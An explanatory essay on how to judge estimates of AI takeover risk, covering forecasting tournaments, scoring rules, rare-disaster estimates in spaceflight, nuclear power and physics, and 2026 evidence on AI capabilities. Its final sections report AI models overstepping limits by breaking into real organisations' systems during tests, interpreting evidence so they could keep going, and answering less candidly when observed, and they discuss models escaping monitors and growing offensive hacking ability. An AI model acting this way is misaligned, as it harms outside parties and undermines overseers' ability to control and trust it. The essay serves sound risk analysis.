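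Another reader pointed out that a low estimate, even if accurate, doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary. A forecaster might give a low probability of AI takeover because she expects strict safety rules. Similarly, astronomers might put the chance of impact from a large asteroid on course for Earth near zero because they are confident that engineers can divert it, but the engineers would still need to do so. With asteroids, though, it is clear what would happen if people did nothing. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case to compare with.

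One answer is to ask for the risk under each policy separately. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) proposes this for later versions of the tournament. Karger also accepts part of the criticism. He thinks officials find it hard to act on a number from a group of strangers, and easier to act on an analyst's account of how something might happen. This suggests publishing the reasons with the number, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

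### Why waiting for the outcome won't settle it

Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so their errors become obvious. For a single unlikely event, the outcome usually reveals very little. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Suppose 2100 passes without one. The sceptics had given that result a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned group had given it 80%, so it favours the sceptics by

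0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25 to 1

After three-quarters of a century without a catastrophe, someone who had initially thought the two estimates equally credible should be about 56% confident in the sceptics' figure, only slightly up from 50%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the concerned group's estimate by about 167 to 1 (0.20 / 0.0012), but people might not survive to use it.

More events help, though slowly. Suppose one forecaster says 1% for each of many unlikely events, and another says 0.1%. Each event that happens favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. Each one that doesn't happen favours the second by only about 1.009 to 1 (0.999 / 0.99). To combine the evidence from separate events, one multiplies these ratios, or equivalently adds their logarithms. If the true rate is 1%, the average event favours the first forecaster by

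0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, so reaching them takes roughly 200 independent events. Even then, there is about a 40% chance that no more than one of the 200 events would happen, which would leave the evidence nearly neutral or favouring the wrong forecaster. If the true rate were 0.1%, it would take more than 400 events to identify the second forecaster as the better one. Forecasts of AI takeover can't be compared this way, because nobody will ever observe hundreds of independent chances for it to happen.

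Narayanan and Kapoor reach much larger numbers with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

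These totals are so high partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so one may get an easier set. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and the number needed would fall to roughly 100,000 under either rule. The two disagree only on events with a true probability below 1%, which would make up about 1,000 of those. Researchers could conceivably collect 1,000 unlikely events of various kinds, so the error is detectable in principle. But they would still have to assume that someone who judges unlikely accidents or elections well also judges AI takeover well.

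Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic rule penalizes estimates that are too low much more than estimates that are too high. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of her range. As they acknowledge in a footnote, she does best by reporting the mean. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a source of inflation, but 3.4% is her overall probability of the event, because she gives the 10% figure a one-in-three chance of being right. The figure is misleading only when people quote it without the uncertainty behind it.

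### How the answer format changes the answer

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, who at first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn American will become president.

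| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answer about AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. The percentages had seemed plausible because they fell between the superforecasters' medians and the specialists', but many of the people who gave them evidently had no firm probability in mind. Some probably meant "possible but very unlikely" and picked a number that sounded right in each format.

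Treating 1 in 30 million as the public's real opinion would be a mistake. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which one changed the answers. When Karger and his colleagues later removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything here". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a better test, in which one group would see the lightning and presidency examples as percentages and another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing more common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

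It matters more whether specialists and superforecasters would change their answers too, but as of September 2024 Karger's team hadn't tried the experiment on them. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because specialists had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could still be very large. The reader who had raised the issue imagined superforecasters' estimates falling a thousandfold and specialists' ten-thousandfold. Their medians of 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction would then become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the well-known disagreement between them would almost disappear. Nobody knows whether anything like this would happen, but the possibility is a good reason not to take the exact size of the gap too seriously.

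Readers also struggle with small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as "5 in every 100", for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some people see 1 in 700 as a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The tournament's result would be clearer if reported as 38 chances in 10,000 of AI extinction according to superforecasters and 300 in 10,000 according to specialists.

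### Four proposed repairs

One proposed solution is reciprocal scoring, the 2022 tournament's method of rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommended it in *Improving judgments of existential risk* before the tournament began. The method relies on the assumptions that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers. If both hold, each forecaster should try to find the right answer and expect the others to do the same. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

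Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions hold for AI extinction. If there is little evidence to find, working harder won't bring anyone closer to the truth. Now that the 2022 medians are public, a forecaster can do well by starting from them and adjusting slightly. Estimates might then converge over the years without anyone learning anything. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares, since it rewards people for predicting the group's view whether or not the group is right.

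Participants in the 2022 tournament who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is some evidence for the low estimates if people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting events. A simpler explanation is that participants with typical views could predict the typical answer by looking at their own.

Organisers can also ask about nearer-term indicators, such as spending on the largest AI experiments, and treat them as early warnings. These questions can be scored, but the results help to decide between two forecasters only if they made different predictions. Morris acknowledges that specialists and superforecasters made similar predictions on many of the tournament's short-run questions. Karger's explanation is that the beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line.

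Indicator questions also involve a trade-off between how easily they can be resolved and how much they reveal about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, but point to a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave it 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure only because the question defined human intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they thought too narrow to matter much for policy. Asking whether AI can overpower institutions would reveal much more about danger than asking about exams, but that question might be impossible to resolve in time.

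Comparisons with known risks can help people estimate ordinary risks. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez had some idea of whether stings kill more people than lightning does. Most people have no idea how the risk of extinction from AI compares with other risks, and the public survey suggests that they may take their answers from the examples instead of using them to improve their own estimates.

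Researchers are also trying to improve how people judge low probabilities in general. People often treat the probability of an unlikely event as zero when they consider it on their own, but tend to exaggerate it when asked. Morris describes plans to test whether skilled forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. By 2024, an early experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with only a few hundred participants, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

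Such training could remove careless mistakes. For example, a program could show a forecaster that her estimates for natural pandemics and for all biological threats imply that nature accounts for 80% of the danger, so that she can revise them if she didn't mean that. But the training can't supply missing evidence about AI, and consistent estimates can still rest on a mistaken premise. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn that a very low estimate is suspect if the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is higher than the estimate itself.

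### A question that nobody answered as reported

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport, as happened with LEAP in 2025. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They asked participants what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

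A share and a probability are different things. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the LEAP case, imagine an expert who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 95% of panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% will choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%

A second expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both experts give the same answer, though the first thinks the chance of rapid progress is 20% and the second thinks it is zero.

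*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mismatch between the question and the reported result. After discussions with critics, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that it needs a way to score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been, and that the panel's vote will provide one.

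The correction fixed the description but not the data. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability, and others probably did the same, because the question ran to more than three pages. Asking for each person's own probability as well would have avoided the problem. The error affected only one of 18 questions, but that question was among the most quotable. The error also matters for the LEAP catastrophe forecasts of 2026, which assumed either slow or rapid progress. Combining those forecasts into a single estimate by giving rapid progress a weight of 23% would be a mistake, because the 23% isn't a probability of rapid progress.

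### Disasters that leave no record

*Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that have been very rare in history or have never happened. Extinction would also leave no one to record it, so its absence from the historical record is less reassuring than it seems.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone, about 350 would still be inhabited after ten centuries. If the chance were 0.1%, about 990 would be. Historians on any surviving planet would find no such disaster in their records, even though the risk is a hundred times higher in the first case. Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survival still favours the lower risk, by about 2.8 to 1 here, because more of the safer planets survive. Others think it shows little or nothing, because survivors could not have observed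 anything else.

This problem applies fully only to extinction. Survivors of an AI takeover would know about it, and earlier failed attempts would probably leave evidence too. A simpler explanation for the lack of past AI takeovers is that, for most of the history of computing, no system could have attempted one, so decades without a takeover are poor evidence about more capable systems.

Track records are also biased against people who predict extinction. If they are right, nobody will be around to check, and each year that humanity survives adds to their apparent failures. Anyone who grades this century's extinction forecasts in 2101 will find that the optimists did better, whether the original risk was 20% or one in a million.

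## How have expert estimates of rare disasters fared in other fields?

Nobody can yet check an estimate of AI takeover against events, but events have provided some evidence about expert estimates of rare disasters in other fields. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, but NASA lost two in 135 flights. The estimates in a famous study of American nuclear reactors have done better, although the study's team greatly overstated their precision. Scientists on a volcanic island checked 110 of their own forecasts and found that most of the important ones had been useful. Critics feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, but it has not.

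### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

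The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped lift the shuttle. Feynman thought a mature design would fail less often, about 1 time in 50, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

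Managers also treated past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints, and the failure of one of these seals later destroyed *Challenger*. In one earlier case, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But NASA had not designed the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not fully understand the joint.

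The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. They favoured 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 by only

0.99999²⁴ / 0.99²⁴ ≈ 1.27 to 1

The full record of two losses in 135 flights favours the engineers' figure by about 260,000 to 1.

The estimates for the shuttle's main engines show that the dispute was not only between engineers and managers. Feynman collected four of these estimates, and the last column shows each multiplied by 135 flights.

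| Who estimated | Chance per flight that the engines cause a disaster | Disasters expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 | 0.45 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

The engines never destroyed a shuttle. If the independent engineer had been right throughout, the chance of such a good record would have been between 7% and 26%, so he was probably too pessimistic about the programme as a whole. But NASA improved the engines over the years, and the early ones may have been as dangerous as he thought. The two lowest estimates came from the organisations with the most to lose from a high one. The engine record doesn't prove either wrong, but it also fits the Marshall engineers' higher estimate well.

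Even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle may have been too low. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. According to collectSPACE, NASA put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. Either NASA was very lucky or the recalculation, made with hindsight, overstates the risk of the early flights.

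### Nuclear reactors

When American officials were planning the first full study of reactor accidents, one of them, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The government went ahead, and Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which took about 60 people three years.

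The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no meltdowns, so the study could not base its estimate on past accidents. It used fault trees and event trees to combine data on failures of pumps, pipes and valves with estimates of human error. Its probabilities had an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, which gave a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a meltdown. For 100 reactors, the study's summary put the yearly chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million, the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000.

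The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the study's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. The data were thin, and the team had poorly handled "common cause" failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. On the other hand, the team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers recommended using the method to find weak points in reactors, but generally not to calculate absolute risks without adequate data.

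The commission then announced that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimates of overall risk (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). The study's defenders also accepted part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high, but that his error bars were 13 times too narrow.

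In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut off cooling water. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was paying too little attention to these dangers. The team's list of weak points was therefore more useful than its final probability estimate. According to Physics Today, a presidential commission blamed poor training, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from previous incidents, and concluded that such an accident "was eventually inevitable", though hindsight may have made it seem so.

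Three Mile Island does not refute Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, because one accident is too few to show whether that figure or the top of his range, 1 in 4,000, is right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts it as the only core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American reactors of this kind. At 1 in 20,000, one would expect 0.19 accidents in that time, and the chance of at least one would be about 17%. At 1 in 4,000, the chance would be 62%.

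The worldwide record looks worse. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years at commercial plants through 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implies fewer than one accident over that period. The comparison is unfair, though, because three of the eight happened at graphite reactors that his team had not studied, and a single tsunami caused another three at Fukushima in Japan.

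Fukushima also shows why common causes of failure matter. The tsunami disabled 12 of the complex's 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Raju mainly criticizes the manufacturers of newer reactors, who had claimed rates of core damage below one in a million reactor-years. He concludes that the record rules out such figures, even if safety has improved steadily. However, none of the accidents happened at reactors of the new designs. The commission similarly objects to historical averages because reactors differ and their owners have made many safety changes. It accepts that analysts should re-examine their methods when calculated and historical rates differ greatly. In its survey of recent calculations for American plants, the middle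 estimate was about 1 in 20,000, the same as Rasmussen's.

Rose and Sweeting used the worldwide record of nuclear accidents to estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, and warned that more than one could occur within a decade. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have about a 30% chance of running for ten years without a core melt. An uneventful decade would therefore be only weak evidence against their estimate, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk.

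### Volcanoes and ice sheets

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a small Caribbean island, began erupting in 1995 and killed 19 people in June 1997. The island's population eventually fell from about 12,000 to 4,000. From December 1997, a panel of scientists repeatedly estimated the chances of explosions, collapses and other hazards, typically over the following year. They combined their judgements with Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

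Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of these forecasts with what happened. They used a version of the Brier score that measures improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The forecasters beat the baseline on 83% of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for saving lives. No hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the range of scenarios they had considered.

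These results are encouraging but weaker than they sound. Aspinall and Wadge had taken part in the work they were grading, and they compared it with an "uninformed" forecast. If that forecast gave every hazard a 50% chance, for example, the scientists could beat it just by putting their estimates on the correct side of 50%. Aspinall and Wadge also report that nobody had died from the volcano since June 1997. They credit this to safety measures informed by the risk assessments, but acknowledge that few, if any, changes to the danger zones can be traced directly to the panel's advice.

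The panel had unusually good conditions for learning. It had fresh measurements from an observatory, knew how similar volcanoes behaved, and usually found out within a year whether it had been right. Experts on ice sheets don't get such quick feedback. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* reports that their 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 extends above two metres if emissions are high. Test questions can reveal which of these experts are overconfident about other quantities, but nobody will know for decades whether this range was right.

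### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier collider. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a black hole or a particle of "strange matter" that would consume the planet. In 2003, an independent panel appointed by CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, found no danger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) revisited the question and again found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

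Their main argument was that similar collisions happen in nature and have not destroyed the Earth. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck it more than 3 × 10²² times with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete research programmes at the collider.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might pass through the Earth, whereas something made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered with further arguments. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, though nobody has observed this directly. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have trapped billions of those made by cosmic rays. Even uncharged ones would get stuck in very dense stars, such as white dwarfs,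 and any dangerous ones would have destroyed those stars long ago.

CERN had an obvious interest in finding its collider safe. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety review team worked there, and according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN never presented the team as independent. One critic, Otto Rössler, wrote papers warning of disaster, but two major journals rejected them and CERN's scientists never formally replied. Despite its conflict of interest, the team had a much better argument, and readers could examine it for themselves.

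The Large Hadron Collider has been running, with breaks, since 2009 without causing a disaster. This is strong evidence against the view that disaster was likely, but it is almost no help in determining whether the original risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some physicists gave extraordinarily low figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 team, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to support that number. Ord and colleagues explained why in the paper that warned against very low estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

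P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

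or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would make almost no difference.

If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

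The safety case for an earlier American collider contained a flaw too. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived, but anyone alive to make that observation would make it however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

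The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which is usually a guess. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. The formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate is overconfident, but it can't give the correct one. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. They praised the analysis of black holes at the collider for doing this, though they still wanted further study before the collider started.

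### What carries over to AI

These four cases can't show how often experts are too complacent, because disasters lead to official inquiries that uncover bad estimates, while fears that come to nothing are mostly forgotten. But they do show which conditions make estimates more trustworthy, and most of those conditions are missing for AI.

Estimates of AI takeover risk have even fewer relevant trials to draw on than estimates of shuttle risk had in 1986, and contained incidents need to be interpreted as carefully as the shuttle's eroded O-rings did. If an AI system gets past one safeguard and another stops it, developers shouldn't claim a margin of safety unless they understand why the first failed and why the second worked.

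People with a stake in the answer have estimated the risks of both the shuttle and AI, but the shuttle managers had an incentive to give low figures, whereas people in AI have incentives in both directions. The collider case is a reason not to reject an estimate just because of who made it, though the independent engineer's view of the shuttle engines is also a reason not to trust one merely because its author had less at stake.

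Models of AI takeover are also less tested than Rasmussen's. His team had failure records for pumps and valves, and still misjudged its own uncertainty. Nobody has comparable records for the ways an AI system might evade control or people might fail to stop it. Lewis and colleagues advised using such models to find weak points and compare safeguards, and distrusting the final probability. That advice therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

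AI also lacks anything like the cosmic-ray argument. No natural process has already tested billions of artificial minds, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, there is no reliable theory to use instead. Without such support, a claim that the risk is one in a billion is not credible. People who give high estimates for AI also have no equivalent of the nearly 2,900 rocket flights that the engineers who warned about the shuttle could draw on. And unlike a volcano, an AI system may behave differently when it detects that scientists are watching it.

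The formula can raise a low estimate of AI risk or lower a high one. Suppose a developer argues that its model has only a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, because a monitor would catch it. If there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of escape if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate for doom rests on an argument that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total falls to about 90%.

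The formula shouldn't be used to correct every forecast. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for mistakes in her reasoning, and a further allowance would then count them twice. Before adjusting a figure, a reader needs to know whether it comes from a single argument or is the forecaster's overall judgement.

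## What evidence other than opinion bears on the risk?

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests that their developers believed were sealed off from the internet, and two models took control of a hardened practice network in every run they completed. Other researchers can check results like these, unlike an estimate of the risk in 2100. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that to escape human control, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The evidence for capability is strong in hacking and weaker elsewhere. Models have overstepped limits to finish their tasks, but Anthropic's review of four such incidents found no sign of a model pursuing any other aim.

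### Longer tasks

Researchers often measure what AI agents can do alone by the length of the tasks the agents complete. They time skilled people on each task and record how often an agent succeeds. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length that agents can manage has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so it roughly triples each year. They reported in February that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. On the seven-month trend, reaching three hours would have taken another year and a half, but by Todd's account, AI passed that mark in April.

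AI models' hacking ability may be growing faster. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since exceeded the projections.

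AI agents are completing steadily longer tasks. This trend worries people because an AI system that humans were trying to stop would have to work without help for a long time. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet do this. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. The trend suggests that these weaknesses are fading.

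Sceptics can reply that an agent with a high success rate on single tasks may still be likely to fail at a long plan. Suppose an agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks, and a plan needs 20 of them in a row. If any failure ends the plan, its chance of success is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if the agent notices each failure and gets one more try, its chance of completing each task rises to 96%, and the plan's chance of success is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from failures, which task-length scores don't measure. A failed programming task usually does no harm, while a failed attempt to get past a security team may alert the team.

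### The practice network

AISI also tests whether models can attack a whole simulated company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build, follows good security practice, and has no deliberately planted way in.

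On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved this cyber test without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test's network to hold "for a lot longer".

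If the model's true success rate in this setup were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the many caveats that AISI listed.

| Test condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Overstates what the public versions would do, but not what the underlying models can do |
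| Automated protection was on, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Made success easier |
| A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended | Made success easier |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Made success easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, because real networks have extra defences and extra weaknesses |
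| No human guided the models, and they might have done better with bigger budgets or better tools | Made success harder |

The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, took the result very seriously. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that AI progress had changed the calculation of risk for every organisation. That conclusion is sensible for cyberattacks, since a company has to defend itself whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system is behind the attack, but it provides little evidence about whether AI systems would start one.

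Sceptics can point to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests on real software and hardware by a security firm. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". (The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.)

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision to rate the model's hacking ability "Critical", its highest level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thought its results supported the rating. That judgment depends heavily on what counts as "hardened", though, and a network with nobody defending it is an easier target than a bank or a power company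 with a security team on duty.

### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its models had broken into three organisations. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had similar incidents. AISI had one too, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had it by mistake.

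Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, the developer told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. The safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
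| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an outside system | Decided that it was in a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

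In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing their task even when this could do harm. It also concluded that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions and no coordination with other agents.

This was harsher than the company's first verdict in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. The company then tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more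 likely to recognise that a system was real.

The finding of no concealment needs a small qualification. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. The model was therefore not fully candid, though this is different from covering up an attack.

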